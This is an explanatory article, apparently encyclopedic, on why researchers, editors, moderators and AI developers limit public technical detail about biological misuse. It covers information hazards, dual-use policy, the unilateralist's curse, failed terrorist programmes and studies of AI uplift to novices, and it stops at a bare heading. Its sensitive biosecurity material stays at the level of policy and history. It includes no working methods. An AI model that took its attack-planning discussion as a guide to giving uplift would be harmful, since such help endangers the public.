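# Restraint in public discussion of biological misuse: why it exists and how communities limit dangerous technical detail

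## What makes biological information dangerous, and who decides what is shared

Restraint in public discussion of biological misuse means leaving out, delaying or limiting technical detail that could help someone turn biology into a weapon. Scientists practise it when they publish, and journal editors when they review. Forum moderators, internet platforms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) practise it when they decide what users may post or ask. Biologists freely share nearly everything they learn, and most never encounter a result they would hesitate to publish.

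*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gives the standard definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters because falsehoods about a vaccine can kill people, but anyone can correct them, while no correction makes a working recipe harmless. Bostrom set out only to catalogue these risks, and he left open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Most of the later argument is about those two questions.

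### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which information is shared. Three of these forms matter most in biology, and an invented livestock disease, Velm virus, can illustrate them.

Suppose a laboratory finds an unusually deadly strain of Velm and puts its full genetic sequence online. The sequence is a data hazard, meaning specific, detailed information that someone could use as it stands. Now suppose a conference speaker shares no data but says that a certain general kind of change should defeat the existing Velm vaccine. The remark is an idea hazard, because a capable listener can work out the details alone, and sometimes needs only to know that something is possible. In Bostrom's example, other countries learned from the demonstration of the atomic bomb that the effort to build one could succeed.

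Finally, suppose a blogger reads some fifteen-year-old papers and writes a post naming Velm as the disease for which governments are least prepared. Every fact in the post was already public, but it still poses an attention hazard, the risk that pointing to a known fact or possibility leads a malicious actor (a state, group or individual who wants to cause harm with biology) to take it up. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search for a long time to find the most effective ones, and anyone who publicly ranks them shortens that search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

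Each form of hazard needs its own remedy. An editor who removes the sequence from a paper withholds the data but leaves the idea in print. A moderator who approves a post because "it's all on the internet anyway" may be right that it reveals no new data or ideas, but has not considered that it may draw attention to dangerous information that is already public.

### Some terms

Biologists call knowledge dual-use when it can serve both good and harmful ends. Taken literally, that covers much of biology, so governments and academies use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm, with little or no modification. DFG and Leopoldina (2022), Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences, also apply the term outside biology, and emphasize whether the results alone could lead to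 damage, without further knowledge or an elaborate process to apply them. At the RAND research institute, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, extended the test from research projects to pieces of information. They call information an "information hazard of concern" when minor changes, or none, would turn it into a significant threat.

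Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. This could include making a brewer's yeast that tolerates more alcohol, so the term alone doesn't indicate danger. In debates about misuse, people mostly use it to mean work that makes a pathogen more dangerous, and current American rules single out that work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The category covers work that seeks certain outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of them, if the consequences for society could also be serious. These outcomes include a more harmful or more transmissible agent, one that resists vaccines or treatment, and the re-creation of an extinct one. Research that might conceivably end up in this category can still get funding, but only after an independent panel concludes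 that it will not.

Uplift is the increase in someone's ability to cause harm beyond what already available resources allow. A forum member who summarises a textbook chapter on Velm provides almost no uplift, because anyone could have read the chapter. A post that explains why everyone's attempts fail at one particular stage, and how to get past it, may provide a lot, even if it is shorter and contains no secret.

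Much of what an attacker would need is tacit knowledge, the hands-on laboratory skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down, such as telling from the look of a flask that a culture is unhealthy. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) lists tacit knowledge with money, time and equipment among the limits on who can misuse a finding. It adds that the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project may be tacit knowledge of a technique rather than an experimental result. Someone who writes down such skill could therefore add more risk than someone who publishes a striking discovery. How much of a barrier tacit knowledge poses remains one of the field's main disagreements.

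### Why nobody can write a list of dangerous facts

Lewis and colleagues argue that biology has no "bright lines" between safe and dangerous facts. A study of how an ordinary drug works helps doctors, but it could also help someone trying to get around the drug. Likewise, an alarming result may warn the people who build defences. If a scientist reports which changes would let Velm escape its vaccine, a vaccine maker learns what the next version must cover and a surveillance laboratory learns what to look for in sick cattle. An attacker can use the same information, and no rewording would prevent that while keeping it useful to the vaccine maker and the laboratory.

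Dangerous information is harder to identify early in research. DFG and Leopoldina observe that the results of basic research are often unpredictable, and that nobody can yet foresee all the uses a finding will lead to. They add that leaving research undone also carries risks if it would have produced a protective measure. Biological knowledge also tends to accumulate in small steps, each building on published work, so a worrying conclusion may rest on findings that are not worrying individually.

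Governments have nevertheless tried using lists. Lewis and colleagues describe an earlier American policy that applied only to experiments that were one of seven kinds and used an organism from a short official list. They note that it is easy to imagine hazardous work that met neither condition. In 2026 the U.S. Government replaced the list-based approach with a risk-based one, in which researchers must consider what a project might lead to, whatever organism they use. Their assessment must cover "informational" risks, and the harms that count against a project can include an information hazard.

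The change makes it harder for scientists to know whether the rules apply to their work, which they could once check against a list. Under the new test, a project has the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with the relevant expertise would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". Experts can disagree about that in good faith, especially if one of them wants to do the experiment. But the certainty a list gave was partly an illusion, because the list covered only dangers that somebody had already thought of. A complete list would also be an attention hazard, because it would be an official catalogue of the most dangerous facts in biology.

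### From freezers to files

Biological security developed around the control of physical materials. A person who wanted a dangerous microbe had to get it from a laboratory, a sick animal or the soil, so governments licensed laboratories, guarded freezers and controlled shipments. Lewis and colleagues argue that information is increasingly the greatest concern. The main reason is that companies and laboratories can now make DNA to order from a written sequence, so the sequence can partly replace a physical sample. Equipment has also become cheaper and techniques easier, which makes knowing how to use them more valuable.

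Information is harder to guard than physical samples. Copying it is free and leaves the original in place, so a laboratory cannot discover the copying by taking inventory, the way it could discover a missing vial. Customs officers cannot stop it, and once a file has spread, nobody can take it back.

Physical materials still matter because information alone cannot produce a microbe, and the American rules on possessing and transferring listed agents remain in force alongside the 2026 policy. That policy also applies mainly to physical work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. If Lewis and colleagues are right,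 the boundary between physical and computational research will become harder to defend as more of the difficult work moves to computers.

The move towards information also makes it more important who receives it. Lewis and colleagues write that a particular fact can be hazardous if a rogue state knows it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does, because the terrorist lacks the means to act on it. They contrast nuclear weapons, which only a large state-like organisation could build even with perfect knowledge, with a flaw in banking software that one person could exploit from home.

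An adversary's skill also affects how much withholding information helps. A sophisticated adversary has probably found the easy facts already, or soon will, so withholding them mainly hurts honest users. When the worry is a large number of unskilled people, publishing even an easily rediscovered fact can be risky, because many of them would never have found it on their own. Together, these observations suggest that information adds most to the danger when it reaches people who are skilled enough to use it but not to find it themselves. Many practical cases depend on how many such people exist for each kind of information, which is an empirical question.

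### The presumption of openness

Scientific results are public by default, so other researchers can check and repeat the work, and people who build vaccines or detection systems can use it without asking permission. Several states have written this default into law or policy, so anyone who wants to withhold results has to justify it.

The best-known American text is a Cold War directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. Three years earlier, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University had studied the flow of American technology to the Soviet Union. The panel found that a significant amount had got through, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it. The directive provides that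 "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control of federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the agency must classify it, and must consider doing so before awarding the grant. Officials may not restrict unclassified work of this kind unless a statute provides for it.

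The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the 1985 directive's principles still largely govern federal research, but named biology as a field with additional controls. The 2026 policy added to those controls. Funders may now attach information-related precautions to a grant, and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, whether or not it is classified. The policy draws partly on a 2023 statute, so it may fall within the directive's exception, but it plainly favours openness less than the directive does. In a summary page with the same title as the policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, says that the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

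Germany protects openness at a higher level, in its constitution. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law states, "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free." DFG and Leopoldina explain that legislators may limit this freedom only to protect other constitutional values, and the limits must be proportionate. Even so, the two bodies accept that a researcher may delay a paper, shorten or omit its most sensitive part if readers are told of the change, or share certain results only with certain people. In their view, complete silence is justified only in extraordinary cases where nothing else would counter the danger.

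### Who decides, and when

Both texts mainly bind the state. But people who are not officials make most decisions about disclosure, and each can act at a different stage.

The researcher makes the first decisions about what to share and knows the work best. A scientist can redesign an experiment, decline to do it, or choose what to write down and whom to tell. Under the American policy, principal investigators (the scientists who lead funded projects) must state in writing, before they apply for funding, whether the work falls into a restricted category, and must keep checking as it proceeds. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited category, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Atanda and colleagues propose similar repeated assessments for information: one with the proposal, another within eight weeks of the start and no later than the midpoint, and a last one at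 the end, because some hazards appear only when the results do. But researchers also have incentives to share their work. Universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers, as Lewis and colleagues remark, and funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public.

Funders have a great advantage because refusing or altering a grant may prevent a hazardous result, whereas everyone who acts later has to manage one that already exists. Institutions also help at this stage. According to DFG and Leopoldina, more than 120 German research organisations have set up commissions or appointed officers to advise on security-relevant work. American institutions that propose or support federally funded work with dangerous potential must form review bodies of at least five members.

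By the time a paper reaches an editor, the work is done and several people already know about it, but the editor can still ask for specialist review, request cuts or decline to publish. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that many journals voluntarily check manuscripts for possible misuse, but do so inconsistently, and that no international standard exists for weighing the risks against the benefits. The American policy suggests only that editors "could consider" stricter review. Authors can also post manuscripts online before any editor has seen them.

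WHO's list of responsible parties includes governments, funders, educators, civil society and, in general terms, private companies. It gives no separate role to people who run discussion venues, though much technical talk now takes place there. Someone who leads a seminar, mailing list or specialist forum can choose the topic and participants beforehand, and can steer the discussion away from a detail while it is going on. A moderator on a large public platform usually sees a post only after it is up, when strangers may already have copied it, and must judge it quickly, often without training in biology.

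An AI developer decides what to share at several stages rather than at a single moment of publication. It selects the training material, trains the model to decline certain requests, decides who may use which version, and monitors use. The model may give information to one person in a private conversation that no editor or moderator sees. The same rule applies to millions of other conversations, including those with students and vaccine researchers who ask about the same virus.

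## Why caution is the default

The usual argument against defaulting to openness has four premises: nobody can undo a release, biological weaknesses are hard to repair, well-meaning experts may come up with more dangerous ideas than attackers do, and the harm could be very large. This argument applies to only a small part of biology. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for people new to the subject, tells researchers not to panic about a project with no more potential for misuse than the median life sciences thesis. The argument matters when someone suspects that something has more potential for misuse than that but cannot yet tell.

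### The four premises

Publication cannot be undone, so waiting keeps open the choice of whether to publish, though it also has drawbacks. Authors must also consider that future readers will have better tools. Suppose a laboratory had posted the genome of the fictional Velm virus in 1995, when nobody could build a virus from a written sequence. The file would have been harmless then, but it would still have been online when made-to-order DNA became cheap. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in an essay on an online forum, suggest asking whether information could become dangerous in five, ten or a hundred years.

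A comparison with software illustrates the second premise. People who find a flaw in a program commonly warn its maker first and tell the public soon afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this often works. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. A new pathogen differs in nearly all these respects. A vaccine may take years to develop or never arrive (HIV still has none), and health workers must give any vaccine that does arrive to people one at a time.

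Locks may be a better comparison than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. Owners could fully fix it only by replacing the systems, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

Some biological safeguards are software, which engineers can patch. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how its scientists discovered a weakness in the programs that DNA companies use to screen orders. They worked quietly with others for ten months, distributed a fix, and published in October 2025. But patching is becoming a less dependable defence for ordinary software. According to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), organisations may now have hours rather than days or weeks to install a patch before attackers exploit the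 flaw, and Microsoft fixed more than 600 flaws in a single month. Biologists have even less reason to copy the disclosure habits of computer security if those habits are failing for software.

The third premise is that biosecurity researchers, rather than would-be attackers, will think of most new threats. Crawford and colleagues suspect that these researchers are often better educated or more creative than attackers, and that there are probably many more of them. Some researchers also look for threats as a job. Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that well-intentioned discussion groups could end up doing most of the world's brainstorming about biological catastrophe. Nobody has counted the ideas on either side, but the premise is plausible for terrorist groups with a few amateur biologists, and much less so for a state that employs hundreds of good ones.

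Unlike attackers, researchers also have a motive to prove that a threat is real. In 2018, scientists published their re-creation of horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, and said one benefit was showing that it could be done. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* rejects this rationale because it would justify creating a new pandemic risk to show that one exists.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the possible scale of harm with the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed at least 50 million people even though only about 2.5% of those infected died. A disclosure that raises the chance of such a pandemic by just one in a million causes 50 deaths on average. Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. But the same arithmetic applies to benefits, because a finding that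 helps to stop a pandemic could save as many lives as a misused one could take. And few hazards are this large. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure of a newly discovered toxin, because the worst case they consider is its use as a weapon of terror. They would want much stronger reasons for publishing something that could help smallpox escape its vaccine, because that could threaten civilisation.

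### Four routes to harm

Crawford and colleagues classify the ways that sharing can go wrong by what gets out (an idea or a working detail) and who receives it (someone malicious or someone careless). Velm can illustrate all four combinations.

| | Reaches a malicious person | Reaches a careless person |
|---|---|---|
| **An idea** | A terrorist reads that Velm could ruin a country's dairy farms and decides to pursue it | A second researcher, hoping to help, publishes a paper that works the idea out in full |
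| **A working detail** | Someone who already wanted to use Velm learns how to get past the step that had stopped them | A student copies a method and misses the sentence about the safety measure it requires |

Discussions of misuse tend to focus on malice, but Crawford and colleagues' clearest real case is one of carelessness. In 1997 a lethal rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand. Australia already used it for pest control, but the New Zealand government had just refused to allow it. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. No secret leaked, and the farmers presumably thought they were solving a problem. They had the means to act and thought the risks were lower than the regulator did.

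Good intentions and professional training still leave plenty of room for accidents. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* recounts that incidents at three laboratories infected six people with the SARS virus in 2003 and 2004, and that over about a decade the United States sent out 575 shipments of live anthrax that it believed to be inactivated. Neither case began with someone publishing too much, but published methods also reach people with less training.

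Sometimes the person who receives dangerous information only passes it on. In one of Crawford and colleagues' invented cases, a researcher learns how a disease called Azure Death could pass from guinea pigs to humans, and tells a journalist in order to warn pet owners. To give the researcher proper credit, the journalist spreads the method along with the warning.

Different routes to harm require different precautions. Cutting a method from a paper does not stop the idea from spreading. A prominent warning may stop a careless reader, but a malicious reader learns from it where to look. Checking that a colleague means well does not help if the colleague is sloppy or talks too freely.

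### What ten years of silence is worth

Information that will eventually become public may still be worth withholding. Bakerlee and Alexanian give a deliberately contrived example in which a new weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody mentions the design, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly 10 years, so the world faces the threat for 20 of the 30 years. If someone describes it publicly today, the world faces the threat for all 30 years, which is 50% longer. Assuming that risk grows in proportion to time, early release raises the design's contribution from 5% to 7.5% of the original total risk.

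Bakerlee and Alexanian write that this could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total risk of a global biological catastrophe. That is correct only if a point means one hundredth of the baseline risk, not one percentage point in the probability of a catastrophe. If that probability were 10% over the 30 years, early release would raise it to 10.25%, an increase of a quarter of a percentage point. This is still alarming, because if the catastrophe killed 50 million people, the increase would amount to 125,000 deaths on average.

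The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the example, each year of exposure adds 0.25% of the baseline risk. Speaking now would add only about 0.25% if other people would have found the design in one year instead of ten, and about 5% if they would have needed 20 years. The example also assumes that the design accounts for 5% of the risk, which is a very large share for a single design. A design that accounted for 0.1% would add 0.05% if someone released it ten years early.

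Risk also need not grow steadily. If the necessary tools will stay expensive for another decade, few people could use the design in the extra ten years, so those years add little risk. Preparation time, however, increases the added risk. If attackers need five years to act on what they read, early release lengthens the dangerous period from 15 years to 25 and adds 3.3% of the baseline instead of 2.5%.

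The example leaves out defences. Suppose defenders could stop the weapon completely within five years of hearing about it. If someone publishes today, the world is vulnerable for the first five years. If everyone stays silent until someone rediscovers the design in year 10, the world is vulnerable from year 10 to year 15. The world is vulnerable for five years in both cases, so even a perfect defence does not by itself favour publication. Telling only the people who can build the defence is better, because they finish before anyone else rediscovers the design. Bakerlee and Alexanian allow for careful disclosure of this kind. Publication is better if an attacker may already have secretly found the design, and if the defence needs more people than anyone could tell in private.

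### The least cautious person decides

Often several people have the same information, and any one of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful releases too common, even when everyone wants only the common good. In the paper's model, each person estimates the value of acting with some random error. If a release would do harm, most people will probably see that. But the information gets out if even one person overestimates its value enough to release it, and this is more likely in a larger group.

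Let *p* be the chance that any one person wrongly releases a harmful item, and *n* the number of people who could. Each holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If they judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one releases the item is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 25 people each independently have a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing dangerous information, the chance that at least one of them does is about 72% (1 − 0.95^25). To lower that to 5%, each person could make the mistake only about once in 500 times. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the horsepox work was such a case, with one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that should be left alone.

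The 72% figure assumes that all 25 people judge independently. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that real people share information. If all 25 trained in the same place, read the same papers and always reached the same verdict, the chance would fall to 5%. If they formed five groups of five, agreeing within each group but judging independently of the other groups, it would be about 23%. Real communities probably fall somewhere in this range. But when people who always agree are wrong, none of them will object, and their unanimous approval is worth little more than one person's. A shared enthusiasm for publishing can also raise *p*. If *p* rose to 30%, 25 people who always agree would release the item 30% of the time.

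Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this position should be less ready to act alone than their own estimate suggests. In one version of their model, a person who alone holds the information should act whenever the estimated value is above zero. If four people hold it, each should act only when the estimate is at least one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error) above zero. Few people can calculate such a threshold in practice, so the paper also offers simpler remedies, such as following an existing institution, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and scientists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the next year.

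It is harder for a group to vote on whether to share information that is still secret. The 2013 version points out that outsiders cannot judge dangerous information without hearing it, and by then it has already been shared with them. Asking one discreet colleague is more practical. Gregory Lewis recommended this in a reply to Crawford and colleagues because these cases are hard to judge and people make mistakes. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, says scientists should seek advice before they do an experiment. He thinks other experts could have suggested safer ways for the horsepox team to get the same benefits.

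Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most cautious person then decides instead of the least cautious. If 25 reviewers must all approve a paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless one, about 72% of harmless papers will be rejected.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that a principle of conformity would only slow progress. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, but argues that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor there. Armstrong (2016), in *Response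 to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, takes a middle position. A chemist who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little damage, because later trials will catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives gain-of-function research on influenza as an example. Publishing a dangerous biological result fits his description well, since no later trial can catch the mistake before readers have the information.

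### Where the objections hold

The most common objection is that someone else will publish the information anyway. Someone often does eventually, but Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that some ideas emerge remarkably slowly. Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace, yet when the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley heard the idea, he exclaimed, "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" A discovery may look obvious to its discoverer only because they have already made it. Publishing first also doesn't stop a less responsible person from publishing later.

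Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the objection that someone else will publish anyway, and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice, because if everyone publishes on the assumption that others will, the assumption comes true. But the rule seems too strict for a result that another journal will print next week, since withholding it delays publication by only a few days. The objection holds for the obvious next step in a crowded field and for many software flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a recent case in which a researcher and several software distributors agreed on five days of secrecy to prepare a fix, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw published it within hours. The objection is much weaker for a result that took rare skill or luck, or an idea that few people have reason to look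 for. If AI comes to speed up rediscovery in biology as well, withholding a result will delay its publication less there too.

Another objection, that capable attackers already read the literature, holds for a state weapons programme and an easily found fact, but not for every attacker or every finding. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. They say that people who can apply a finding but not discover it are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, and that who falls within it depends on the information. If the information is a ready-made tool, the zone includes beginners. Even a well-staffed state laboratory may learn something from an insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had.

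It also assumes that people notice what is already public. Esvelt observes that synthetic biologists knew someone could build a virus like horsepox, but most people would not have made the connection until news articles spelled it out. He regards each further mention of a public hazard as part of a tragedy of the commons, in which citations that seem harmless individually combine to make dangerous details easy to find. However, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such work would remain technically challenging even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. Both views can be true, and only evidence about real attackers can show how much each matters.

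The third objection, that defenders need to know, is strongest for diseases that are already evolving in nature, where Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the adversaries. Surveillance laboratories need to know which mutations to watch for, and there are too many laboratories for a private warning to reach them all. The objection is weak where knowing how to attack does not help anyone to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design is no use to someone building a bunker. Bakerlee and Alexanian think that much of biological defence is similar, because cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines should work against many threats, including some that nobody has described. Other threats need a specific countermeasure, such as a new drug. The people who could develop it do need the details, but they are usually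 few enough to tell directly.

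## How much public information helps an attacker

The case for caution rests on the assumption that public information can bring someone closer to a biological weapon. The evidence comes from the few groups known to have tried to make one, and from recent experiments in which people with little training attempted harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work. It suggests that public discussion can give a group the idea, but that carrying it out has usually been much harder than reading about it, though AI may be making it easier.

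### What drew al-Qaeda to biology

The best-known evidence of an attention hazard is a message by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said had come from the office of the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef. One held the message, in which Zawahiri wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make.

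René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna date the message to 15 April 1999 in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The journalist Peter Bergen gives the same date in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, as excerpted on the website 911plus. The date also fits with Zawahiri and Atef starting their weapons programme in May 1999.

The message is good evidence of what Zawahiri believed, because he had little reason to mislead Atef, but it is weaker evidence of what caused al-Qaeda's interest. Pita and Gunaratna report that al-Qaeda already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, thought a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995 had prompted the interest. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of a 1997 television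 appearance in which William Cohen, the American defense secretary, used a bag of sugar to illustrate the danger of anthrax. A photograph of the appearance was allegedly found in Afghanistan.

These explanations could both be true, since a group that already wanted to kill on a large scale could have noticed both the cult's attack and the American alarm. The message therefore supports the claim that public worry helped turn such a group towards biology, but it does not show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have overlooked biological weapons.

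Zawahiri then turned to the open literature, reading most of a book on the subject and using its references to list journal articles and further books for Atef to find. But in the same message he told Atef that looking for a specialist would be "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way".

Zawahiri's specialists made little progress. The programme began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist failed to obtain what he needed and complained about money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The next man in charge had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned his laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. He tried to start again in Indonesia, but a scientist there refused to help.

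Nobody knows whether al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme would eventually have succeeded, because the invasion of Afghanistan cut it short. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than intelligence agencies first thought. The case shows that public information was not enough for al-Qaeda to build a weapon in about two and a half years, with very little money and without the right people.

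### Money and staff without success

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose attack Tenet had in mind, had far greater resources, including trained staff, ample money and good equipment. Because it was a religious organisation, Japanese law also gave it tax exemptions and some protection from state interference. Using testimony from the trials of the cult's leaders, RANE (2004), a risk analysis company, counts 17 known chemical and biological attacks or attempts between 1990 and 1995, seven of them biological. The cult killed people with nerve agents, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its biological attacks failed.

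This failure is evidence that money and scientific training are not enough. It does not prove that biology is too difficult for terrorists, as people often claim, or that information was unimportant, because an experienced adviser might have recognised the cult's mistakes and corrected them. Most of the recent research is about whether a written source or an AI system could take that adviser's place.

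An older Japanese case suggests that even condemning a weapon can encourage someone to develop it. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, led Japan's biological weapons programme in the 1930s and 1940s. Some histories report that he was encouraged when the Western powers repudiated such weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, because he reasoned that nobody would bother to ban something useless. The story is plausible, but it depends on one man's reported motives, and Japan's military ambitions gave the country other reasons to want new weapons. It is also a poor argument against the ban, because the protocol contained no information about how to make the weapons. Unlike al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, Ishii had the staff and facilities of a state, and his programme killed many people in China.

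### The argument over tacit knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, offers a general explanation for such outcomes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the main difficulty is using facts and materials rather than getting them. Using them depends on tacit knowledge, much of which is held by teams rather than individuals. A weapons programme must therefore recruit the right people, keep them together and let them learn from one another. Secrecy makes this harder, because people hiding from the police cannot easily hire experts, ask outsiders for advice or share what they have learned.

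The history of state programmes supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Pita and Gunaratna note that the United States and the Soviet Union employed specialists from many fields and still ran into serious problems, some of which ended whole lines of research. If she is right, one more published paper would do little to help most terrorist groups, unless it puts practical know-how in writing.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each kind. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and adapting it to new conditions takes months to years. Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented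 takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learned it from teachers in well-equipped laboratories and did not have to work in secret. The reply also deals more with individual skill than with organisation, though organisation is half of Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Its most important premise, that the simplest route needs only basic skills, is hard to debate in public because proving it by describing the route would create an information hazard. Outsiders must therefore largely take it on trust.

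Both sides can agree that technology affects how much an attacker needs to know. A company that sells made-to-order DNA saves its customers from learning how to make it. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, might go further by giving a lone attacker the advice an experienced colleague would provide. Researchers can partly test this by comparing how people do the same work with and without AI.

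### Tests on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave eight sets of hard questions and computer exercises to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the work and used either several leading language models or ordinary internet sources without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 participants who had scientific backgrounds and could program to one of these conditions. The other ten, who came from fields such as philosophy and English, alternated between the two.

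AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, though the comparison was not quite fair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

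In one exercise, every participant received the published paper that described the method they needed, and AI gave no advantage. The average score was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature. If so, AI helps novices partly by finding the right public document, and a person who points them to that document gives similar help. However, the exercise was flawed because participants did not see a required part of the instructions and the AI models sometimes refused to answer.

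Planning an attack is closer to the real danger than answering test questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon in which 527 non-experts, 139 of them working on biology, wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased AI model, another used ordinary internet search, and a third planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

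The AI produced no "material" uplift in biology, although it did in the radiological scenario. To meet that standard, AI had to improve at least one measure by a statistically significant amount equal to at least a tenth of its scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A smaller or less consistent benefit would not have counted. The experts also judged that 19% of the biology plans written with AI contained expert-level instruction. Gupta and colleagues mention an earlier RAND trial of 2023 models that also found no significant difference, but it had only 15 teams.

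Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial from the AI developer's own safety testing. Novices who used its new model, Beam, wrote lower-scoring plans than novices who used a rival model, Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had no internet-only group, so it tested only whether Beam adds to the help people can already get from another AI model. That comparison matches the definition of uplift and is reasonable for a company about to release a model. But if every company compares its model with the latest rival, small increases could add up to a large one that no single test detects.

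### Tests in the laboratory

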